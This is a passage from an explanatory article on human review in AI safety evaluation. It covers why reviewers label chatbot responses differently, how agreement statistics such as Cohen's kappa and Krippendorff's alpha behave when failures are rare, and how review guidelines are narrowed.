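# Narrowing Review Guidelines and Calibrating Reviewers in AI Safety Evaluation

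## What safety reviewers label and why they disagree

Safety review is the stage of testing an AI system in which people judge whether its responses are acceptable. Developers and outside researchers prompt a chatbot or other language model, collect its responses, and give them to reviewers (also called raters, annotators or labellers), who label each response using a written guideline (also called a policy, rubric or codebook). Two careful reviewers often label the same response differently even when they use the same guideline. Much of the work in safety evaluation is finding out why and deciding which of these differences to eliminate.

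### The parts of a review

Every review involves a prompt, a response, a guideline and a set of labels, but reviewers do not always see all four. For *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), reviewers read both the user's request and the model's response but were told to score only the response, on a scale up to 10, where 10 meant direct, detailed help with something harmful. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), reviewers saw only the prompt and rated it on a four-step scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The researchers later merged the four steps into two labels.

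Missing context can affect a reviewer's label as much as the contents of the guideline. The rubric in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) covered only the output and left out the user's request. In three cases, the human rater and the model judge (a language model that labels outputs against a guideline) disagreed about a reply that rejected a harmful premise and then explained the facts. Whether such a reply answers the user directly or redirects the conversation depends partly on what the user asked.

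Guidelines range from a single sentence to a large set of documents. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the long ones. A language model drafted a specification for each of 84 kinds of harm, and safety experts revised them. Each specification contains a definition, the underlying principles, and the behaviours it prohibits and permits. Each test prompt then gets its own checklist of yes-or-no questions about concrete harms. Every question has exemptions, such as for an explicit refusal or ordinary legal knowledge, so that a reply isn't counted as unsafe merely for touching on the subject.

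Labelling is one part of a longer process, which *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) maps using 132 publications and ten interviews. A team first chooses the items and writes the guideline, then recruits and trains reviewers and collects their labels. Next it checks the quality of the labels. If the quality falls short, the team changes the process or the labels and tries again. Otherwise it moves to adjudication, where somebody settles the remaining disagreements.

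Reviewers may be crowdworkers, specialists or salaried staff. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) used a data company's stable group of 20 to 30 long-term annotators, while *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) used two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology to judge mental-health chatbots. Reviewers usually label independently; *Paved with True Intents*, for instance, hid each reviewer's answers from the others. To settle disagreements, the two trainees followed a deference rule they had agreed on beforehand, whereas *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* sent items with large discrepancies to a second round of human review.

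The review process normally ends with a gold label, which the guideline's owners treat as correct. Several of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but still gave each a single gold label because the next step in the project required one.

### Where the labels go

The most visible use of safety labels is to compute a score. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that 98.76 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's responses to rule-breaking requests counted as harmless, with a margin of 0.29 points. The company's later card for Claude Opus 5 reports both this kind of rate and an over-refusal rate, which is how often the model turns down a benign request, so Anthropic needs labels for two kinds of mistake. Model judges now do much of the labelling, but human labels are commonly the standard for evaluating those judges. Li and colleagues,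 for example, treated human labels on 236 responses as correct and ranked automated methods by how closely they matched.

Labels also influence release decisions. Google's guidance for developers describes evaluations during training that compare a model with its launch criteria, and separate "assurance" evaluations that a group outside the development team runs for governance and review. Anthropic wrote that testing had informed its deployment of Claude Opus 4.6.

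Some labels are also used for training after the test. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that screens prompts and responses and was trained on human labels for whether the prompt was safe, whether the response was safe and whether the model had refused. Developers also use labels as reward signals, so a reviewer's reading of an unclear sentence can affect how the next model behaves.

A percentage alone does not show any of this. If another team had applied the same guideline to the same responses and chosen different labels, the score would have changed even though the model had not. Someone comparing two models, or this year's model with last year's, then cannot tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models and how much from the reviewers.

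### One reply and three reviewers

This invented example, which is not medical guidance, shows how reviewers can label the same response differently. A user has missed a dose of a medicine and asks a chatbot whether to take a double dose next time. The chatbot replies that this is "usually fine, but check the leaflet". The guideline's only line on the subject is that a response is "unsafe if it gives harmful medical advice". Three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Carol, label the reply independently.

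Ana labels it unsafe. The thought of a patient swallowing two doses at once alarms her, so she labels the user's plan instead of the chatbot's reply, which she finds acceptable. Her instructions were to label only the reply, so this is an execution error caused by misreading the task.

Ben hesitates, then labels the reply safe. He can't tell from the guideline whether "harmful" means harmful to most people who might ask or harmful to anybody, or whether a reply that sends the user to the leaflet "gives advice". He chooses the lenient reading. If the guideline had included a sentence about patients on riskier medicines, he would have labelled the reply unsafe without hesitation. This problem is policy ambiguity, which means that the wording allows more than one reading.

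Carol labels it unsafe. She can see both of Ben's readings and does not much care which one was intended. She thinks a chatbot should not reassure anybody about doses, however rare the injury, because a patient who reads "usually fine" may never open the leaflet. Ben trusts adults to open it. Because they disagree about values, a clearer sentence might get Carol to comply without changing her mind.

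The reviewers vote two to one that the reply is unsafe, but the two "unsafe" votes have unrelated causes. If Ana corrected her slip, she would vote "safe" with Ben, and the majority verdict would become "safe" even though no reviewer had changed their opinion.

This kind of disagreement can change a model's score. Suppose a test has 1,000 replies, 30 of which resemble this one, and everyone agrees the other 970 are safe. The model scores 100 percent harmless on Ben's reading and 97 percent on Carol's. In Anthropic's figures, the gap between Claude Opus 4.1 and its predecessor was smaller than those three points. That gap may still be real, but disagreement over a small share of replies can shift a score by more.

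### What each cause calls for

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that infers a reviewer's implicit rules from their labels. It distinguishes the same three causes, calling them operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism, and pairs each with a different response. Ana needs better training, and her team needs quality control that catches such slips. Ben needs a clearer guideline. Carol understood the task and the guideline, so her case instead calls for deliberation about whose view of harm the guideline should adopt, or how it could accommodate more than one.

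Their examples come from real practice. Many safety datasets contain both a user's prompt and a model's response but only one label, which makes Ana's mistake more likely even where the instructions warn against it. A ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a reply may quote such language to teach about it. Majority voting, the usual way of settling disagreement, treats a reviewer's mistake and an ambiguous rule alike. It leaves the ambiguous rule unchanged for the next reviewer and, as Oesterling and colleagues point out, it may silence a minority whose objection had merit.

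Mistaking the cause of disagreement can also cost reviewers their pay. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues on managers who treated low agreement as a sign of bad work and rejected large numbers of workers. Disagreement that widespread more likely comes from unclear instructions or unanswerable items, and removing reviewers doesn't fix either problem.

Harvey and colleagues rightly give unanswerable items their own category, impossibility, in which the item itself lacks information that a reviewer would need. The missed-dose exchange partly fits this category, because nobody names the medicine and the danger of doubling a dose depends on the medicine. Adding context or removing the item from the test would help there. Harvey and colleagues also list identity, the problem of labels that come from the wrong kind of labeller, such as a language model standing in for people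 in a survey of human preferences.

The two groups differ on how to handle disagreements about values. Harvey and colleagues list the same remedy for subjectivity as for ambiguity, which is better instructions and a refined set of labels, while Oesterling and colleagues would first have people deliberate. In practice, repairing an ambiguous rule usually requires somebody to take a side on values too. To help Ben, the guideline's owners have to decide whether "harmful" refers to the typical patient or to the most vulnerable one. They will either adopt Carol's view by choosing the vulnerable patient or overrule her, though they may believe they are only tidying the wording. Oesterling and colleagues make the point with a principle from a published AI constitution that asks for outputs which encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Nobody can make this vague phrase precise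 without choosing whose understanding of the words will count.

The mental-health project made such a choice. One of the checks in Lyu and colleagues forbids a chatbot to give a dose, or instructions for taking, any medicine that its reply names, but allows it to name a medicine or teach the user about it. Reviewers who apply this check no longer have to estimate harm, but they must fail correct advice about doses along with dangerous advice. The rule therefore reflects a judgement about how much help to give up for how much safety. It also leaves gaps. Read literally, it allows the missed-dose reply, because "usually fine, but check the leaflet" names no medicine. While marking conversations, the team found four open questions about its rules, and one clinician answered them in writing. That is a sensible way to settle them, but everyone who applies the rules must now follow one person's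 judgement.

### One stated standard or many views

The purpose of the labels determines whether Carol's dissent is a defect or a finding. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the two possible aims prescriptive and descriptive. Under the prescriptive approach, reviewers apply the single standard stated in the guideline and set aside their own opinions. In the missed-dose task, they would judge whether the reply breaks the rule. Under the descriptive approach, reviewers would instead say whether they personally consider the reply unsafe, and the labels would work like a very fine-grained opinion survey.

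The prescriptive approach suits anybody who needs consistent behaviour from a system or a team. Röttger and colleagues give the example of social media companies, which moderate posts under their own detailed policies. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Testing whether a chatbot follows its developer's rules similarly means judging its responses against a set policy. Among current benchmarks, *BabelSafe* (2026) uses several language models as labellers to check each item against a stated rule. It keeps an item only if at least four of the models agree, which also removes some of the items on which the rule is hardest to apply.

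Another advantage of a written standard is that outsiders can read it and object to it. Under this approach, disagreement among reviewers can only mean that they misapplied the guideline or that the guideline was inadequate, and either is a reason to act.

The descriptive approach is for learning what people think and how widely they differ. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements on AI harm, is an example. It criticizes the habit of averaging disagreement away as noise, and studies how traits of the reviewers and features of the prompts contribute to the ratings. A developer might want such data before writing a rule about medicines, to find out how many people share Carol's view and who they are.

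Asking reviewers for their own opinions also has drawbacks. Röttger and colleagues note that a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of reviewers per item. A genuine difference of opinion also looks the same in the data as a careless click. Reducing the answers to one label per item would discard the disagreement that this approach is meant to record.

Röttger and colleagues, who also compared the two kinds of instruction in an experiment, consider neither superior. They object to datasets whose makers never chose between them. The one-line rule on harmful medical advice is an example. It is worded as a standard, so its owners may assume the labels reflect that standard, but it gives so little guidance that Ben and Carol can only fall back on their own opinions. The instructions in *Paved with True Intents* deliberately left one point open, asking reviewers to use their own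 judgement about where clear cases end and borderline ones begin.

The prescriptive approach does not eliminate personal judgement either. Röttger and colleagues concede that a guideline with a clear ruling on every possible item is an ideal that writers can only approach, and that reviewers will fill the gaps with their own views. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this latitude "discretion", a term borrowed from law, and argues that it is unavoidable because principles conflict with one another or fail to decide the case. Guideline writers can narrow this discretion and specify who exercises it, but some will probably remain when the next unusual question about a medicine comes up.

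## Agreement statistics and what a target can mean

To find out how much its guideline still leaves to personal judgement, a team can have two or more reviewers label the same responses independently and count how often they match. Many projects set a target for this, such as 90 percent agreement or a kappa of 0.8. The same labels can meet one target and badly miss the other, especially when few responses are unsafe.

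Agreement statistics mean little unless the labels meet certain conditions. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, ask for reviewers who work separately from the same instructions, and for a random or nearly random sample of the items. Labels that reviewers have discussed don't qualify, because agreement between them no longer shows what the guideline achieves by itself.

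### The main measures

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers chose the same label:

Pₒ = matching items ÷ all items

Percent agreement suits unordered labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", and it is easy to understand. But it can be high even when the reviewers have done nothing useful. If two reviewers each label a random 94 percent of responses safe without reading them, they will still agree on about 89 percent of the responses.

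Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this expected agreement:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Multiplying the two reviewers' shares for each label and adding the products gives Pₑ. For the random labellers, that is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.887. Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. It suits exactly two reviewers who both label every item. A weighted version counts near misses as partial agreement on an ordered scale, such as the four-step harm scale in *Paved with True Intents*.

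Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers, provided every item gets the same number of labels. For each item it finds the share of reviewer pairs that match:

Pᵢ = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) ÷ m(m − 1)

Here m is the number of reviewers and nₖ is the number who chose label k. Ana and Carol voted "unsafe" on the missed-dose reply and Ben voted "safe", so one of the three pairs of reviewers agrees and Pᵢ is one third. Pₒ is the average of Pᵢ over all items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared label shares, calculated from all the reviewers' labels pooled together. The final step is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

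Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreements instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For two reviewers and two possible labels, this becomes 1 − (n − 1)d ÷ (n₀n₁), where d is the number of items the reviewers disagree on, n is the total number of labels they assign, and n₀ and n₁ are the number of times they use each label. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two observers judge ten items and disagree on four, using one label 14 times and the other 6 times. Alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) ÷ (14 × 6), or 0.095, so the observers did barely better than chance even though they agreed on 60 percent of the items.

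Alpha works with any number of reviewers, with missing labels, and with ordered or numerical scales as well as categories. On ordered and numerical scales, it weights each disagreement by its size, so the analyst's choice of scale changes the result. In another of Krippendorff's examples, the same labels from four observers give an alpha of 0.743 when treated as unordered categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as evenly spaced numbers.

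Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance:

Pₑ = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) ÷ (q − 1)

In this formula, q is the number of labels and pₖ is the average share of label k across reviewers. It suits unordered labels from two or more reviewers. With two labels, its estimate of chance agreement shrinks towards 0 as one label becomes rare, while kappa's estimate grows towards 1.

Numerical scores, such as the ten-point harm ratings in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, call for an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between items. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, distinguishes several versions. Two of them treat the reviewers as a sample from a larger pool of possible reviewers:

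ICC(2,1) = I ÷ (I + R + E)

ICC(2,k) = I ÷ (I + (R + E) ÷ k)

I is the variance between items, R is the variance from some reviewers scoring consistently higher than others, and E is the remaining variance. The first formula gives the ICC of a single reviewer's score, and the second gives the ICC of the average of k reviewers' scores. If I is 4, R is 1 and E is 3, a single score has an ICC of 0.50 and the average of five scores has an ICC of 0.83. A team that reports 0.83 should therefore keep averaging five scores per response. If it later switches to one reviewer per response, the relevant figure is 0.50.

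### How rare failures change the figures

Suppose two reviewers label 100 responses. They agree that 90 are safe and 2 are unsafe. They disagree on the other 8, and each reviewer labels 4 of those "unsafe". A second pair also disagrees on 8 responses, split the same way, but agrees that 46 are safe and 46 are unsafe.

| | Unsafe responses rare | Labels evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 90 | 46 |
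| Both say unsafe | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first reviewer says unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second reviewer says unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Agreement specific to "unsafe" | 33% | 92% |

In the first case, each reviewer labels 94 responses safe and 6 unsafe. The chance agreement used in kappa is 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. The chance agreement used in AC1 is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113), or 0.91.

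Agreement specific to "unsafe" leaves out the responses that both reviewers passed. It is twice the number of responses that both flagged, divided by the total number of "unsafe" labels from the two reviewers, which here gives (2 × 2) ÷ (6 + 6), or 33 percent. Each reviewer flagged a third of the responses that the other flagged.

Kappa falls so far because it compares the number of disagreements with the number expected by chance. If two reviewers each flagged 6 percent of responses at random, they would disagree on only about 11 in every 100, so 8 disagreements is most of what chance would produce. If they each flagged half at random, they would disagree on 50, and 8 is a small fraction of that.

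This often happens in real projects. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), untrained coders labelled texts for a series of studies. In the four studies where fewer than 14 percent of labels were positive, the coders agreed more than 85 percent of the time, yet alpha was below 0.45. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked a language model's annotations of 25 records of AI agents' work. Nearly all the experts' labels were "correct", and kappa was 0.067.

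Many statisticians call this the kappa paradox and treat the low figure as a fault in kappa. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox tends to appear when one of two outcomes makes up more than 60 percent of cases, and the paper recommends a measure such as AC1. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* keeps kappa and adds a version adjusted for prevalence and bias, which for two labels equals 2Pₒ − 1.

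I think these remedies hide what matters most in safety review. The adjusted version of kappa gives 0.84 in both columns of the table, so it can't distinguish reviewers who find the same failures from reviewers who mostly don't. AC1 is worse, because it would still be 0.91 if the first pair had agreed on 92 safe responses and no unsafe ones, with the same 8 splits. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also covers this situation, in which AC1 is close to the raw percentage and kappa is below zero. AC1 describes overall agreement fairly, but nearly all of that agreement is on responses that both reviewers considered safe.

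Hayes and Krippendorff point out that kappa has its own flaw. It estimates chance agreement from each reviewer's separate labeling rate, so it can be higher when reviewers disagree systematically. If all 8 splits in the rare case had gone the same way, so that one reviewer flagged 10 responses and the other only 2, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.31, while alpha would stay at 0.29. James treats alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two reviewers with complete data, but Hayes and Krippendorff correctly match it to Scott's pi. That older measure pools both reviewers' labels before estimating chance agreement.

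A safety team should therefore publish the four counts, from which readers can calculate the other agreement statistics. With more than two labels or reviewers, it should publish a breakdown by label, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical)* recommends for Fleiss-type measures. The headline results should include percentage agreement, agreement specific to "unsafe", and either kappa or alpha. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly reports alpha, kappa and percentage agreement together for model judges, because safety labels are often lopsided.

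High percent agreement does not make a low kappa acceptable. When three language models labelled answers for *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025), they agreed on most of one category because nearly every label in it was "false", but they did not agree on which answers were the exceptions.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

The most familiar scale for kappa comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which calls values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch wanted consistent words for discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis from patient records, and they described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". The neurologists agreed on the diagnosis for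 48 percent of the New Orleans patients, and the diagnosis counts give a kappa of 0.30, about the same as for the two safety reviewers who agreed 92 percent of the time.

Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a manual for text-coding software, gives his advice to reject data with an alpha below 0.667 and to treat 0.800 as reliable in most cases, but to require a higher alpha where a mistake could endanger somebody's life. Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* traces the 0.8 to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis that correlations between hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was lower. Researchers in computational linguistics adopted the number for a quite different purpose, training classifiers.

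In psychology, Domenic Cicchetti proposed in 1994 that agreement below 0.40 was poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. Psychiatrists later disagreed about such labels over the field trials for DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The trials had two clinicians interview each patient separately, which is a harder test than having both judge the same interview. Before the results came out, Helena Kraemer and colleagues on the DSM-5 team wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be almost miraculous, that 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal, and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They cited the modest agreement that doctors reach on physical examinations. Robert Spitzer, who had led the third edition, and two colleagues objected that researchers in their field had long considered anything under 0.4 poor.

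The trials then reported 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.28 for major depression, a figure the published report called "questionable". Both sides had a point. A standard that no branch of medicine meets is of little use, but a patient whose diagnosis depends on which clinician they see has a problem however consistent other doctors are. Neither side's labels measure how much harm the inconsistency does.

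The 0.29 from the rare-failure case is fair by Landis and Koch's convention, poor by Cicchetti's, acceptable by Kraemer's, and a reason to discard the data by Krippendorff's. Researchers also adjust the conventions they borrow. *Listening to the Workforce* (2026), which compared a language model's coding of construction workers' posts with human coding, set a minimum kappa of 0.70 and cited both Krippendorff and Landis and Koch, but neither Krippendorff's two cut-offs nor the Landis and Koch scale has a boundary at 0.70. The VERA-MH study of mental-health chatbots used the same threshold.

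A scale made for one statistic can also mislead when applied to another. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. On the Landis and Koch scale, their agreement is "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore advises against using the scale for AC1. A team trying to meet an agreement target shouldn't be free to choose the statistic after seeing the results.

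### How precise the figure is

An agreement figure is also an estimate from a sample. In the rare-failure case, if one reviewer had changed a single label, kappa could have dropped from 0.29 ("fair") to 0.13 ("slight") or risen to 0.42 ("moderate").

A rough standard error for kappa is √(Pₒ(1 − Pₒ) ÷ N) ÷ (1 − Pₑ), where N is the number of items. The numerator is the same for both columns of the table, but the denominator is 0.113 in the rare-failure case and 0.5 in the even case. A fuller formula, which also allows for uncertainty in the label frequencies, gives 95 percent confidence intervals of −0.07 to 0.65 for the rare-failure case and 0.73 to 0.95 for the even case. The rare-failure interval is nearly useless because it includes both chance-level agreement and a respectable score. Agreement specific to "unsafe" is no more precise, because it depends only on the 10 responses that at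 least one reviewer flagged.

Hayes and Krippendorff recommend bootstrapping alpha, which means repeatedly resampling the existing pairs of judgements and recalculating it. In their example, five observers rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-step scale and reached an alpha of 0.76. After 10,000 resamples, the interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81. The probability that the true value was below 0.70 was about 1 percent, and that it was below 0.80 about 95 percent. Estimating these probabilities is a better way to test a target than checking whether the point estimate exceeds it.

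The number of responses a team needs depends mostly on how common failures are. If the proportions in the table held, narrowing the interval for kappa to plus or minus 0.10 would take about 1,300 responses in the case where failures are rare and about 110 in the even case. Teams can save effort by adding responses that are likely to be unsafe, and the extra failures help show what reviewers disagree about. But the resulting kappa measures agreement on the enriched sample, not on ordinary traffic.

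### Working back from the decision

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives sensible advice on targets, which is that good agreement depends on what people will do with the assessment. Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a chatbot, one with a true failure rate of 2 percent and the other 1 percent. The reviewers have a 5 percent error rate in both directions, so they pass one in 20 unsafe responses and flag one in 20 safe ones. The measured failure rate is then:

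measured rate = true rate × 0.95 + (1 − true rate) × 0.05

The worse version scores 6.8 percent, with 1.9 points from correctly flagged failures and 4.9 from false alarms. The better version scores 5.9 percent, with 0.95 points from correctly flagged failures and 4.95 from false alarms. The better version has half as many failures, but its score is only about an eighth lower because most of the flags on either version are false alarms.

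If the developer knew the error rates exactly, it could undo the distortion by subtracting 0.05 from each measured rate and dividing by 0.90. That correction assumes reviewers make mistakes at the same rate on both versions. If they wrongly flagged 6 percent of the better version's safe responses, perhaps because that version discusses sensitive subjects more openly, its measured rate would be 6.9 percent and it would appear worse than the other version.

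Label errors also increase the number of responses the comparison needs. With these reviewers, a one-point difference needs about 5,600 responses per version to just clear a 95 percent margin of error, compared with about 1,100 if the labels were perfect. More responses won't correct for a false-alarm rate that differs between versions.

Whether an agreement target would have revealed the problem depends on which responses are used to measure agreement. If the two reviewers make their errors independently, they will agree on 90.5 percent of the worse version's responses, with a kappa of 0.25. On a practice set in which half the responses are unsafe, the same reviewers with the same error rates would have a kappa of 0.81. That passes Krippendorff's threshold of 0.800 and counts as "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, yet most of the responses they flagged in the real evaluation would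 be false alarms.

The developer can instead start by deciding how many false alarms it can tolerate. Suppose it accepts one for every 200 safe responses and still accepts that reviewers miss one failure in 20. The measured failure rates become 2.4 and 1.4 percent, which are close enough to the true rates for a comparison. If we again assume independent errors, reviewers this accurate would have a kappa of about 0.75 on the worse version. So 0.75 is a reasonable target for this decision on this sample, but not for the better version, where the same reviewers would reach only 0.62 because failures are rarer.

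Because the kappa target changes with the failure rate, I'd rather teams set limits on false alarms and misses directly. That requires a sample with gold labels the team trusts, much like the samples behind the accuracy targets companies set for content moderators.

Another option is to count a response as unsafe only when both reviewers flag it. If their errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and the measured rates become about 2.1 and 1.2 percent. Independence is a large assumption, though. If a badly worded sentence in the guideline causes the false alarms, both reviewers may misread it the same way, and adding a second reviewer helps much less. Their measured agreement would also be higher than if they had made separate mistakes.

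Whether errors are scattered or shared also matters for training. Reidsma and Carletta simulated data with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, and trained a neural network on them. When the errors were random, the network learned the real pattern even from labels with a low kappa. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned the overuse and scored well on test data that contained it too. In one condition this happened even with kappa above 0.8. For a safety classifier trained on human labels, a high overall agreement figure is not enough. Someone also needs to check which responses the reviewers disagree on and whether the errors run in one direction.

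### Agreement and validity

Validity is whether the labels capture the harm they are meant to capture. A guideline might tell reviewers to label a response unsafe if it contains any word from a fixed list. Careful reviewers would all produce the same labels, so percentage agreement would be 100 percent and kappa would be 1. Yet they could flag 30 responses, of which only 12 are truly unsafe, and miss 8 other unsafe responses. Measures of agreement can't detect these errors because they compare reviewers' labels only with each other.

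Few real guidelines are this crude, but the mental-health rule in Lyu and colleagues is somewhat similar, because it fails any response that gives a dose for a named medicine, even if the dose is correct. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. A team under pressure to meet an agreement target will be tempted to use such guidelines, because reviewers can agree on a count of forbidden words much more easily than on a judgement about danger.

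Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, separates three things that people often call reliability. Stability is whether one coder gives the same label again later, and drift reduces it. Replicability is whether different coders with the same instructions give the same labels, which agreement statistics estimate. Accuracy is whether the labels match a trusted standard. He regards accuracy as the strongest evidence but notes that such a standard rarely exists, and that coders would be unnecessary if one covered all the data. In safety review, even a perfect match with the gold labels shows only that reviewers apply the guideline as its owners intended. Checking whether the owners have understood the harm requires outside evidence, such as specialist review or records of what happened to users.

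Low agreement between reviewers limits how valid their labels can be. If each response has one correct label, at least one reviewer is wrong whenever two disagree. If they disagree on 8 of 100 responses, at least 8 of their 200 labels are wrong, so their average error rate is at least 4 percent. It may be much higher, since they can also agree on a wrong label. Numerical ratings have a similar limit in classical test theory, where scores can't correlate with an outside criterion more strongly than the square root of their reliability. An ICC of 0.50 caps that correlation at about 0.71.

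Some labels can still be good despite these limits. One of the two reviewers might be right every time, and the average of many inconsistent scores can be dependable even though each score alone is not. The limits also do not apply under Röttger and colleagues' descriptive approach, where a response need not have a single correct label. According to Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, the basic assumption of agreement studies is that data are reliable if coders can be shown to agree. This assumption fits only the prescriptive approach.

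Agreement can also rise without any improvement in the guideline. Krippendorff lists several ways to inflate it, including recruiting coders who know each other well, letting them discuss how to interpret the instructions, and training them thoroughly without recording what the training contained. Reviewers prepared this way share an understanding that isn't written down. Their labels may be good, but a new team that receives only the guideline has no reason to expect the same agreement.

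## How guidelines are narrowed and reviewers calibrated

A new team can learn reviewers' shared understanding only if somebody writes it down. Safety teams do this by revising the guideline until it settles the cases reviewers disagree on, and they calibrate reviewers on practice items before labelling starts. Researchers describe both steps in the appendices of benchmark and model papers. These descriptions are good evidence of what teams do but poor evidence that it works, because the papers rarely include a second group of reviewers who skipped the step.

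### Defects in published guidelines

Many published guidelines have defects. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, searched 3,233 papers from three leading conferences on language technology and found 677 that involved human evaluation. Only 202 of those, about 30 percent, included the reviewers' instructions. Those 202 papers contained 227 guidelines, and 77 percent of the guidelines had at least one defect.

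They sorted the defects into eight types. The two most common were definitions open to several readings and rating scales whose points had no stated meaning. Five others were missing edge cases, reliance on specialist knowledge, bias towards one result, neglect of ethical matters such as privacy, and needless rigidity. The eighth covers everything else. Crowdworkers following one guideline had to pick the better caption for an image, with "better" defined as their own subjective judgement. That instruction would be sensible under Röttger and colleagues' descriptive approach, so whether it is a defect depends on what the researchers wanted from the labels.

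Ruan and colleagues' list of guideline flaws includes rigidity, which is a risk when narrowing a guideline. In their example, reviewers must score a summary sentence by sentence and add up the scores, even for coherence, which is a property of the whole summary. Reviewers could follow that instruction consistently and still fail to measure coherence.

The 77 percent comes from tasks such as summarization, dialogue and question answering, and safety guidelines may be better or worse. A missing privacy notice also counts as much as an undefined label. Two students judged each guideline, with a kappa of 0.72 on the published ones, and a third settled their disagreements. Ruan and colleagues noticed that guidelines with more defects tended to have lower agreement. They mention one guideline with no defects and a kappa of 0.81, and another with three defects and a kappa of only 0.50 to 0.64. Those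 were different projects with different reviewers, so the wording may not explain the difference.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) turn the eight types of defect into a checklist in *Thomson*, a report on a language model that Thomson Reuters built for legal and other professional work. A language model drafts the guideline, people revise it against the checklist, and a second model pass looks for remaining defects. Experts spend time on it only after that. Chen and colleagues warn against trusting a model alone to catch ethical oversights and unconscious bias. Ruan and colleagues earlier tested automatic detection, and their recommended method scored 0.58 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed defects and false alarms. It used an OpenAI model now several generations old. Newer models probably do better, but Chen and colleagues give no detection rate for theirs.

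### Ways to narrow a guideline

The easiest fix is to specify what reviewers are judging. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusions or in distress, human reviewers see the full conversation with one exchange highlighted. The model judge's prompt marks the earlier turns as context and limits the rating to the last user message and reply. A rule like this guards against Ana's mistake in the missed-dose example, where she labelled the user's plan. It also keeps a bad early reply from lowering the score of a later one. The rule suits harm that occurs in a single reply, but reviewers may need to rate the whole conversation when a chatbot encourages a delusion a little more each turn.

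Guideline writers can also replace evaluative words with features that a reviewer can point to. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* told reviewers to ignore polish and ask whether the response would materially help someone do harm. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, counts a response as dangerous if it endorses, enables or normalizes a dangerous action. Both criteria are clearer than "harmful". A reviewer can underline a sentence that endorses a dangerous action, for example, but reviewers could still disagree about what counts as "materially" helping or "normalizing".

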